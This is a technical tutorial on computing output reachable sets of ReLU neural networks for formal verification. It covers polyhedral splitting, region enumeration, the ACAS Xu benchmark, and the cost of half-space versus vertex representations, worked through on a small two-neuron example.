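# Output reachable sets of ReLU neural networks: polyhedra, interval boxes and their trade-offs for verification

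## What an output reachable set is and which questions it answers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. Engineers usually check a network by running it on many inputs, but the inputs it may meet in use form a continuous range, so they can't test them all. The output reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a chosen set of inputs. Engineers can use this set, or a somewhat larger set that contains it, to show that a statement holds for every input in the chosen set, for example that a steering command never exceeds a certain angle. Computing such sets is part of neural network verification, the field that tries to prove properties of networks mathematically.

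The networks treated here use a single nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so the reachable sets of ReLU networks have flat sides.

### The network and a small example

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, z ↦ Wz + b, where z is the layer's input vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. A hidden layer then applies ReLU to each entry of the result, and each entry is one neuron. The last layer often has no ReLU. Verification starts after training, so W and b are known constants.

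The following network is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)
- y1 = h1 + h2
- y2 = h1 − h2

At the input (0, 0), both sums inside the ReLUs equal −1, so h1 and h2 are 0 and the output is (0, 0). At (1, 1), the sums are 1 and −1, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the output is (1, 1). At (1, −1), the sums are −1 and 1, so h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and the output is (1, −1). These three runs don't cover the infinitely many other inputs in the square.

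### Sets with flat sides

To reason about infinitely many points, a program needs a finite description of them. A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality c·x ≤ d. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, written Ax ≤ b with one inequality per row of A. A polytope is a bounded polyhedron, although *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), uses the term for any intersection of half-spaces.

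A box is a polytope with a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate, l ≤ x ≤ u. The input set of the small network is the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Storing a box with n coordinates takes only 2n numbers, but none of its inequalities relates one coordinate to another. For example, the smallest box containing the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the whole unit square (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

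Most computations on polyhedra can be done by solving linear programs. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function c·x over the points with Ax ≤ b. For instance, over the input square, x1 + x2 − 1 reaches its maximum of 1 at the corner (1, 1). Linear programming solvers can also check whether a polyhedron is empty, a test that verification uses constantly.

A norm measures the size of a vector by one number. Three are common:

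- the 1-norm, ‖y‖₁ = |y1| + … + |ym|
- the 2-norm, ‖y‖₂ = √(y1² + … + ym²), which is ordinary length
- the infinity norm, ‖y‖∞ = max(|y1|, …, |ym|)

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the output (1, 1) are 2, about 1.41 and 1. Norms also describe input sets. The condition ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε lets each coordinate of x0 change by at most ε, so it defines a box centred on x0. Verifiers use such boxes to test whether small disturbances of an image can change its predicted label.

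### The safety condition

Write f for the network and X for the input set. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, define the output reachable set as

Y = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

They take X to be a polyhedron or a finite union of polyhedra, and prove that Y is then a finite union of polyhedra too. A safety specification is a set S of allowed outputs. Everything outside S, written ¬S, is the forbidden region, and the network is safe exactly when

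Y ∩ ¬S = ∅,

that is, when no reachable output is forbidden. Suppose the small network must keep y1 at or below 1.5. The allowed set is then a half-space, and the forbidden region consists of all outputs with y1 > 1.5. All three outputs computed above are allowed. Safety requires the same of every other reachable output.

A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. A typical specification requires the correct label to have the highest score for every input in X. The allowed set is then a polyhedron with one inequality for each incorrect label. The forbidden region is a union of half-spaces, because the specification fails if any incorrect label scores higher than the correct one.

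Verification tools often work with the forbidden outputs rather than the allowed ones. Specifications in the annual competition for these tools describe a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is forbidden. A property counts as proven when a tool shows that no counterexample exists, and as violated when a tool finds one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

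### Exact sets and over-approximations

Computing Y exactly shows whether the network is safe. If Y does not overlap the forbidden region, the network is safe, and if it does, some input produces a forbidden output. Because exact computation takes a lot of computing time, many methods instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set Ỹ that contains Y and possibly other points. Interval arithmetic, for example, propagates lower and upper bounds through the layers and produces a box.

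An over-approximation Ỹ can prove safety, because if Ỹ avoids the forbidden region, so does the reachable set Y inside it. An overlap between Ỹ and the forbidden region is inconclusive, since it may consist entirely of points that the network never produces. Suppose a method encloses the small network's outputs in a set that contains (2, 0), which violates the limit y1 ≤ 1.5. This is a false alarm, because the network can output (2, 0) only if h1 = h2 = 1. That requires x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, so x1 = 2, but the input set only allows x1 up to 1.

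When an over-approximating verifier fails to prove a property, its result may not show whether the alarm is false or real. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network in which such a verifier returns a margin for each case, positive if it has proved the property there. The first margin is −2.1, but running the network on the suspected counterexample shows that its output is allowed. The paper then splits the problem into cases and splits those again, giving four. Two are proved safe, with margins of 0.4. A third has a margin of −0.3 and is another false alarm. The fourth has a margin of −1.4, and running the network on its suspected counterexample confirms that the input violates the property.

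The outputs of actual runs form a set inside Y. Conversely, this set can prove a violation if it contains even one forbidden output, but it cannot prove safety, however many allowed outputs it contains. The competition's rules therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation when tools disagree, and the organisers run the network on the input that tool submits.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if it settles every property given enough time. Liu and colleagues define completeness by two conditions: the verifier never returns "unknown", and the property is violated whenever it returns "violated". *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) states only the second condition, which is enough for a tool with only two possible answers. A verifier that computes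 a single over-approximation without refining it is sound but incomplete.

These definitions assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Reluplex, an early complete verifier (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), used floating-point numbers for speed. Its developers monitored the accumulated rounding error but stated that this did not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, a tool keeps its points for a counterexample if the submitted input obeys the specification exactly and the recomputed output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001. However, such a counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool that proved the property.

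### Activation patterns and unstable neurons

Exact answers take a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. A neuron is on at a given input if the value entering its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. (Some papers count zero as on, which doesn't change the output.) An input's activation pattern lists whether each neuron is on or off. In the small network, the input (0, 0) has the pattern (off, off), (1, 1) has (on, off), and (1, −1) has (off, on).

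Once the activation pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. Both operations are affine, so the whole network reduces to one affine map. With the pattern (on, off), the small network computes y1 = y2 = x1 + x2 − 1, and the inputs that share this pattern are those with x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1. The same holds in deep networks. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) shows that once the status of the earlier neurons is fixed, the value entering the next ReLU is a linear function of the input, so the condition on its sign is a linear inequality. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one such inequality per neuron, so the description of a single region grows in proportion to the size of the network.

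The number of regions is the harder part. A neuron is unstable if the value entering its ReLU can be negative or positive over the input set. Both neurons of the small network are unstable because each receives −1 at (0, 0), while one receives 1 at (1, 1) and the other receives 1 at (1, −1). A stable neuron is either always on or always off over X, so it needs no case distinction. A network with U unstable neurons has at most 2^U activation patterns (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), and each neuron that a tool proves stable halves that limit.

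The true range of a neuron is rarely known, so tools compute a lower and an upper bound for the value entering the ReLU. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies a neuron as active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero, and unstable otherwise. Loose bounds can make a neuron look unstable when it is not, which gives an exact method more cases to rule out. This is one reason why even exact verifiers compute good over-approximations.

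### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the evidence on how these methods perform comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. Katz and colleagues report that the original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. Engineers exploring a replacement developed 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

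Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them determine which of the 45 networks is used: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. The other five are the inputs of each network. They are the distance to the intruder, the angle towards it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score, whereas classifiers usually pick the class with the highest.

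Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away (at least 55,947.691 feet) and much slower than one's own aircraft (at most 60 feet per second against at least 1,145). It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, so the input set is a box and the allowed set is a half-space. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. For this property, the forbidden set is the polyhedron of score vectors in which "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores.

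Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow intruder, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A violation shows only that a network breaks the specification as written, and the specification itself may need correcting.

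With 300 neurons, a network could in principle have 2^300 activation patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex examined far fewer. Its developers found that fixing about a tenth of the neurons as on or off often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the rest. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition still used the benchmark, running properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. It allowed 116 seconds for each of these 186 problems, some of which had originally taken days.

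### Three questions about the same set

"Verifying" a network can mean computing its whole reachable set, bounding one number over that set, or answering yes or no about one property. In property 1 of ACAS Xu, the reachable set is every combination of five scores that the network can output when the intruder is distant and slow. The number to bound is the largest score for "clear of conflict", and the yes-or-no question is whether that score can exceed 1,500.

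Each task requires less information than the one before. If the exact set is stored as a list of polyhedra, solving one linear program per polyhedron gives the largest score, and comparing that score with 1,500 answers the yes-or-no question. These steps can't be reversed, because the largest score for one piece of advice doesn't determine the other four scores, and "yes, it stays below 1,500" is consistent with a maximum of 1,499 or 300. Computing the whole set is worthwhile when many specifications apply to the same inputs, or when nobody has yet decided which outputs to forbid.

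The one-number question often concerns a norm. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) measure how far a compressed network can stray from the original by the largest norm of the difference between their outputs over all shared inputs. Such a maximum can be bounded above and below without computing the exact reachable set. Any run of the network gives a lower bound, and any over-approximation of the set gives an upper bound. In the small network, the run at (1, 1) shows that the largest 1-norm is at least 2. The usefulness of the bounds depends on the gap between them. Strong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle is known only to lie between −40 and 80 degrees, a range that is correct but too wide to be of much help.

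A yes-or-no search can stop at the first counterexample, and it can discard a whole region of inputs as soon as a rough enclosure shows the region to be safe. This saves a lot of computation in practice, but the question is still hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved it NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly would also quickly solve a large class of famously difficult search problems. Their proof translates logical formulas into ReLU networks. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. One neuron can therefore compute "q1 or q2 or q3", and a network built from such pieces can output a certain value only if the whole formula has a solution. The two larger questions are at least as hard, because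 exact answers to them would also answer this one.

Bisection can also use yes-or-no answers to estimate a number. To find the largest possible steering angle, one asks whether the angle can exceed 20 degrees, the middle of the range, then asks about the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Seven questions narrow the range from 120 degrees to less than one. But each question is a full verification problem, and successive problems repeat much of the same work. Strong and colleagues therefore built the search for the maximum into an existing verifier, Marabou, and this was faster than repeated yes-or-no calls.

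## Computing the exact set by splitting polyhedra layer by layer

A program can build the exact reachable set one layer at a time. It cuts the set entering a layer into parts on which no neuron switches between on and off, applies one affine map to each part, and passes the results to the next layer. All the parts are polyhedra, and the proof of this also provides a method for computing them.

### Why the pieces remain polyhedra

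Suppose the set entering a layer is a polyhedron Ax ≤ b and the layer computes ReLU(Wx + θ), where θ is the vector of biases.

The image under the affine map consists of every z for which some x satisfies both z = Wx + θ and Ax ≤ b. These conditions are linear in x and z together, so they define a polyhedron in a larger space, and dropping the x coordinates leaves the image. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes these coordinates one at a time. To eliminate a variable t, it rewrites each inequality that contains t as a lower bound L ≤ t or an upper bound t ≤ U. A suitable t exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound, so the inequalities L ≤ U, one for each pair, can replace the originals. The list of inequalities may grow but stays finite, so the image is also a polyhedron.

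For example, the conditions x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 describe a triangle. To find the values of z = x1 + x2 − 1 on this triangle, we substitute x2 = z + 1 − x1. The conditions become x1 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ z and z ≥ 0. Combining the two bounds on x1 gives z ≤ 1, so the image is the interval from 0 to 1.

The layer then applies the ReLU. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off. A point z fits the pattern if zi ≥ 0 where neuron i is on and zi ≤ 0 where it is off. This adds one linear inequality per neuron, so the points of a polyhedron that fit the pattern also form a polyhedron. On it, ReLU(z) = Pz, where P is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. This map is linear, so the image is a polyhedron too. A layer of n neurons has 2^n patterns, and every z fits at least one of them, so the layer turns one polyhedron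 into a union of at most 2^n polyhedra. If a union enters the layer, the same argument applies to each of its members. Repeating the argument for every layer proves the theorem of Xiang and colleagues for the whole network. An output layer without a ReLU transforms the polyhedra but doesn't add any.

Neighbouring pieces share their boundaries, because a value of exactly zero fits both states of a neuron.

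Gokavarapu (2025) proves the theorem for all layers at once in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. The proof treats the values before and after every ReLU as extra variables, so each activation pattern of the whole network defines one polyhedron in a much larger space. Projecting the union of these polyhedra onto the input and output coordinates gives all the network's input–output pairs. Two of the polyhedra meet only where the input to every ReLU on which their patterns differ is zero.

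### The 2017 algorithm on the small network

Xiang and colleagues turned the argument into a program. For each polyhedron entering a layer and each activation pattern, the program does the following:

1. It restricts the polyhedron to the points with that pattern, by adding (I − P)(Wx + θ) ≤ 0 for the neurons that are off and −P(Wx + θ) ≤ 0 for those that are on.
2. If no points remain, it discards the pattern.
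3. Otherwise it applies the affine map and sets the coordinates of the neurons that are off to zero. The result is the set of all P(Wx + θ).

In the small network, the values before the ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 − 1. The corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square map to (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). These four points are the corners of a diamond, and the lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 divide it as follows.

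| Pattern | Corners of this part of the diamond | After the ReLUs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (on, off) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, −2) | segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) | segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| (off, on) | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−2, 0) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1) |
| (off, off) | (0, 0), (0, −2), (−1, −3), (−3, −1), (−2, 0) | point (0, 0) | point (0, 0) |
| (on, on) | (0, 0) only | point (0, 0) | point (0, 0) |

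The pattern (on, on) leaves a single point because z1 + z2 = 2x1 − 2, which is never positive in the square. Both points in the output column lie on the segments, so the exact reachable set is the V of points with 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 1 and |y2| = y1. Its tip is at (0, 0) and its ends are at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The largest y1 on the V is 1, so the network satisfies the limit y1 ≤ 1.5 for every input in the square. The V is not convex, because the point (1, 0) lies halfway between its two ends but the network can't output it. Any single polyhedron that contains the V must also contain this point, so an exact method has to store a union of polyhedra.

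### A missing matrix in the printed formula

For patterns that mix on and off neurons, the 2017 paper prints the image as y = Wx + θ, without the matrix P, so the neurons that are off keep their negative values. At the input (1, 1) of the small network, the values before the ReLUs are (1, −1). The printed formula passes −1 to the output layer and gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 1).

Over the whole input square, the printed formula replaces the two arms of the V with two triangles. One has corners (0, 0), (−2, 2) and (0, 2), and the other has corners (0, 0), (−2, −2) and (0, −2). Because y1 is at most 0 in both, a verifier that followed the formula would wrongly conclude that y1 ≤ 0.5, although the input (1, 1) gives y1 = 1. The omission adds unreachable points and also removes reachable ones, and the removal makes the method unsound.

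The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because the derivation contains the correct step y = Px and a drawing in the paper shows the mixed pieces as segments on the axes. Xiang and colleagues also ran their test network on 8,000 inputs, and all the outputs lay in the computed set, which would be surprising if their program had kept the negative values. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) repeats the formula without the matrix, so anyone who implements either theorem has to put it back. The main theorem of the 2017 paper also has a wrong sign in the restriction step. Rearranging −P(Wx + θ) ≤ 0 gives −PWx ≤ Pθ, as in the paper's listing of the algorithm, but the theorem has −Pθ on the right.

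### Splitting on one neuron at a time

The 2017 program tries every pattern of a layer on every polyhedron, even if most patterns turn out to be empty. In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues instead process a layer's neurons one by one. If a polyhedron contains both positive and negative values of zi, the program cuts it at zi = 0, keeps the positive part, and projects the negative part onto zi = 0. The projection is the correct image of the negative part because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

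In the small network, the program first cuts the diamond at z1 = 0. The triangle with the pattern (on, off) stays unchanged, and the rest of the diamond flattens into the segment from (0, −3) to (0, 1). For the second neuron, z2 is never positive on the triangle, so the triangle collapses without a cut into the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The program cuts the other segment at z2 = 0. Its upper part runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and its lower part collapses into the point (0, 0). The upper part already contains this point, so the program deletes the point and two segments remain.

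Before splitting, the program computes the range of each zi by linear programming and skips the neurons that are always on. This reduces the computation, and Tran and colleagues used it to compute exact reachable sets of ACAS Xu networks. The sets consisted of tens to hundreds of polyhedra.

### 1,250 polyhedra instead of 2^49

Xiang and colleagues tested their program on a network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, with random weights. The input set was the cube in which each input lies between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer produced 20 polyhedra, and the number grew to 1,250 by the last hidden layer. On a laptop, the computation took 1,238 seconds without parallel computing. The program can divide the polyhedra entering a layer among processor cores because they don't depend on one another. With four cores, the computation took 705 seconds, a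 speed-up of about 1.8 times.

With 49 neurons, the worst case is 2^49 polyhedra, or about 5.6 × 10^14. The program found roughly one for every 450 billion in the worst case. Exact computation is possible for such a network because the actual number is so much smaller, though twenty minutes is a long time for 49 neurons.

### Why so few patterns occur

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With two inputs, two crossing lines divide the input space into four regions. A third line crosses each of the first two at most once, so it passes through at most three regions and cuts each in two. Three neurons therefore create at most seven regions, although they have eight possible on/off patterns.

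In general, n hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n. Seven planes in three dimensions make at most 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64. The cube in the 2017 experiment intersected only 20 regions because many of the boundaries between regions can lie outside it. In the small network, the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 1 cross at (1, 0), on the edge of the input square, and the region in which both neurons are on also lies entirely outside the square.

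In later layers, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. It is still flat within each region formed by the earlier layers, so a layer of seven neurons can cut each region into at most 64 parts. Seven such layers can therefore produce at most 64^7, or about 4.4 × 10^12, regions. This limit is only 128 times smaller than 2^49, so hyperplane geometry alone does not explain why the experiment ended with 1,250 polyhedra.

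Typical networks offer a better explanation than the worst case. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) cites Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 result that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of regions in a network with random weights grows like m^d/d!, where m is the total number of neurons and d the number of inputs. Depth doesn't appear in this estimate. With d fixed, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the estimate by 2^d, whereas it squares the number of possible activation patterns.

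Region counts for trained networks are close to what this formula gives. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and enumerated every region of each network over the whole input space. The table compares their average counts for four inputs with m^4/4!.

| Hidden layers | Neurons (m) | Regions found | m^4/4! | Possible patterns (2^m) |
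|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 65,536 |
| 4 layers of 8 | 32 | 35,767 | 43,691 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 2 layers of 16 | 32 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 layers of 16 | 48 | about 223,000 | 221,184 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 layers of 16 | 64 | about 624,000 | 699,051 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The formula holds only up to a constant factor, so part of this agreement may be luck. It also fails for very narrow networks. Four layers of four neurons had 448 regions on average, while a single layer of 16 neurons had 2,517.

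The formula is much less useful for a small input set. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons and five inputs, it gives 2 × 10^10 regions. Yarbrough and colleagues enumerated the regions of one such network over a bounded set of inputs and found 39,835. For the 2017 network, the formula gives about 19,600, which is about 16 times the 1,250 polyhedra found in the cube.

It is hard to calculate the exact number of regions without listing them. As Yarbrough and colleagues report, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman showed in 2025 that counting the regions is #P-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. #P contains problems of counting solutions, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. The sum of binomial coefficients above is quick to calculate, but it is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more than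 d of them meet at a point. The hard cases must therefore be networks whose hyperplanes are not in general position.

### Walking from region to region

A program that works layer by layer produces no results until it reaches the last layer, and must keep all the intermediate polyhedra in memory. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) instead finds the regions one at a time. It starts at a random input, fully computes the region around it, and then moves into the neighbouring regions.

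In the small network, suppose the walk starts at (0, 0), where both neurons are off. The starting region is the part of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1. Crossing the line x1 + x2 = 1 turns the first neuron on, and crossing x1 − x2 = 1 turns the second one on. Each of the two new regions borders only the starting region and the edge of the square, so the walk ends after three regions without checking the pattern (on, on).

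To find the borders of a region, the program writes down one inequality per neuron and removes the redundant ones. An inequality a·x ≤ c is redundant if the maximum of a·x subject to all the other inequalities is at most c, so the test is a linear program. In the starting region, for example, x1 ≤ 1 is redundant because adding the inequalities of the two neurons gives 2x1 ≤ 2. Checking the inequalities against a box around the region first removes up to 90 percent of the redundant ones with little computation.

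Each remaining inequality marks a border with a neighbouring region, unless it is a limit of the input set. Crossing a border usually flips one neuron, but neurons in later layers can flip at the same border. Vincent and Schwager prove that only neurons whose boundary coincides with the crossed border can change, so the program can derive the new pattern directly from the old one. Any two regions are connected by a chain of neighbours, so the program eventually finds them all. It then computes the image of each region under that region's affine map, and the union of these images is the reachable set.

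The number of borders also stays manageable. Gaines and Bi prove that, for all but exceptional weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. In an ACAS Xu network, on average at most about ten of a region's 300 inequalities form its borders, so most of the work is identifying them.

The walk can stop as soon as it finds a forbidden output, which accounted for its entire speed advantage in a small test by Vincent and Schwager. They tested property 3 of ACAS Xu, which concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violate the property, the walk took 0.01 seconds, while an exact layer-by-layer method took 5.5 and 6.7 seconds. For two networks that satisfy it, the walk had to visit every region and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

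The largest network they enumerated models an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. It had 93,298 regions, and the computation took 44 hours on a desktop computer. For two networks with 128 neurons each, one with eight inputs and one with ten, Gaines and Bi gave up on a full enumeration after 8 million regions.

Some questions can be answered without completing the walk. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) explains why a network chose one action over another, using a program that starts at the input in question and walks until it reaches a region where the network chooses the alternative.

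### Enumerating regions in parallel

The walk is hard to divide among processors, because each must check which regions the others have already visited. Hyperlyve, a program by Yarbrough and colleagues, avoids this by walking layer by layer. It first walks through the regions of the first hidden layer alone. Each region then becomes a separate task, in which a processor walks through the parts that the next layer cuts it into, and so on down to the last layer. Regions of the same layer never overlap, so no two processors can find the same part, and they need no shared list of visited regions.

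At each crossing, the algorithm solves a linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. If the ball's radius is practically zero, the region is empty or flat, and the algorithm skips it. Otherwise, it computes the region's borders and corners together.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, Gaines and Bi's program, under a one-hour time limit. The table shows five of their eight networks.

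| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 7, of 8 to 256 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 77.6 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940.2 s |

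The paper's advertised speed-up of more than 150 times is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve's speed-up over RPM on the same network is about 44 times. The test machine had 64 cores, so these figures depend on how well each program uses parallel hardware as well as how much work it does. Hyperlyve has no advantage on small networks, and RPM was slightly faster for LunarLander.

The table also shows that a network's size is a poor predictor of its number of regions. LunarLander has 128 neurons, eight inputs and 734 regions in the tested set, while Stanford Bunny has 48 neurons, three inputs and over forty times as many regions.

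Listing millions of regions is worthwhile if the property is much easier to check inside each one. Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve to prove that a physical system returns to its resting state. They train a network whose output must be zero at rest, positive elsewhere, and decreasing as the system moves. Inside a region the network is affine, so only the equations of motion remain nonlinear. For systems with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve checked valid networks in 3.2 to 3.3 seconds. The two best tools of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, examined the whole input set at once and timed out after an hour. The networks were tiny, though, with 24 neurons and 100 to 200 regions each.

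The enumeration times in the table cover only the regions in the input space. To get the output set, a program must also compute the image of each region under its affine map. If the map is invertible, the program can simply substitute the inverse into the region's inequalities. Otherwise it must compute a projection, as for both arms of the V, where the map flattens a triangle into a segment.

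## Ways of storing a polyhedron and what each operation costs

The splitting algorithms repeatedly apply an affine map to a polytope, cut it with a half-space, test whether the result is empty, and find the range of a coordinate to see whether the next neuron can switch. The work each of these four operations takes depends on how the program stores the polytope.

### Half-space form

Half-space form represents a polytope as a list of inequalities Ax ≤ b. Cutting the polytope with another half-space adds one row. Testing for emptiness requires solving one linear program, and finding the range of a coordinate requires solving two, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.

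The affine map z = Wx + θ can be much harder. If W is invertible, the program substitutes x = W⁻¹(z − θ) into every inequality, and the number of inequalities stays the same. For the first layer of the small network, solving z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 − 1 gives x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2. The four inequalities of the input square then become −4 ≤ z1 + z2 ≤ 0 and −2 ≤ z1 − z2 ≤ 2, which describe the diamond.

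Many maps in a network have no inverse, because every neuron that is off replaces a coordinate with zero. The program must then eliminate variables. With Fourier–Motzkin elimination, ten lower and ten upper bounds on a variable produce 100 new inequalities. If these split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable, and so on, the next two eliminations produce 2,500 and then about 1.6 million. Most of them are usually redundant, but identifying the redundant ones requires solving a linear program for each inequality.

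### Vertex form

Vertex form lists the corners, or vertices, of the polytope. All other points are weighted averages of the vertices, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Without solving a linear program, an algorithm can apply an affine map by mapping each vertex, find the range of a coordinate by comparing its values at the vertices, and check whether the polytope is empty by checking whether the list is empty.

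The cut is hard because new vertices appear where the edges of the polytope cross the cutting plane, and the list doesn't record which vertices share an edge. In the small network, the first neuron cuts the diamond at z1 = 0, and (1, −1) is the only vertex on the positive side. Its edges to (−1, 1) and (−1, −3) cross the line at the new vertices (0, 0) and (0, −2). The segment from (1, −1) to the opposite corner (−3, −1) also crosses the line, at (0, −1), but this point is not a vertex because the segment runs through the interior.

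*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) finds edges by testing the midpoint of each pair of vertices. Two vertices share no edge if their midpoint is also a weighted average of vertices that leaves out at least one of the two. For example, the midpoint of (1, −1) and (−3, −1) is (−1, −1), which is also the midpoint of the other two corners of the diamond, so these two share no edge. Testing each pair requires solving a small optimisation problem, and a polytope with 32 vertices has 496 pairs. After the ReLU, the method solves another problem for each point to remove those that are no longer vertices.

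### Why conversion can explode

Inequalities are convenient for cuts and vertices for affine maps, so a program could switch between the two. Early exact tools did this. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) name the constant switching as a main reason these tools were slow.

A polyhedron can have far more vertices than inequalities. The cube −1 ≤ xi ≤ 1 in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2^n vertices, because each coordinate of a vertex can be −1 or 1 independently of the others. In 20 dimensions, there are 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image can vary, the input box has 1,568 inequalities and about 10^236 vertices.

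The cross-polytope |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1 has the opposite problem. It has only 2n vertices, at ±1 on each axis, but its half-space form needs 2^n inequalities ±x1 ± … ± xn ≤ 1, one for each choice of signs. In three dimensions it is the octahedron, with six corners and eight faces. None of the inequalities is redundant. For any choice of signs, the point whose coordinates have those signs and absolute value slightly above 1/n violates the matching inequality. It satisfies all the others, because changing even one sign lowers the sum below 1.

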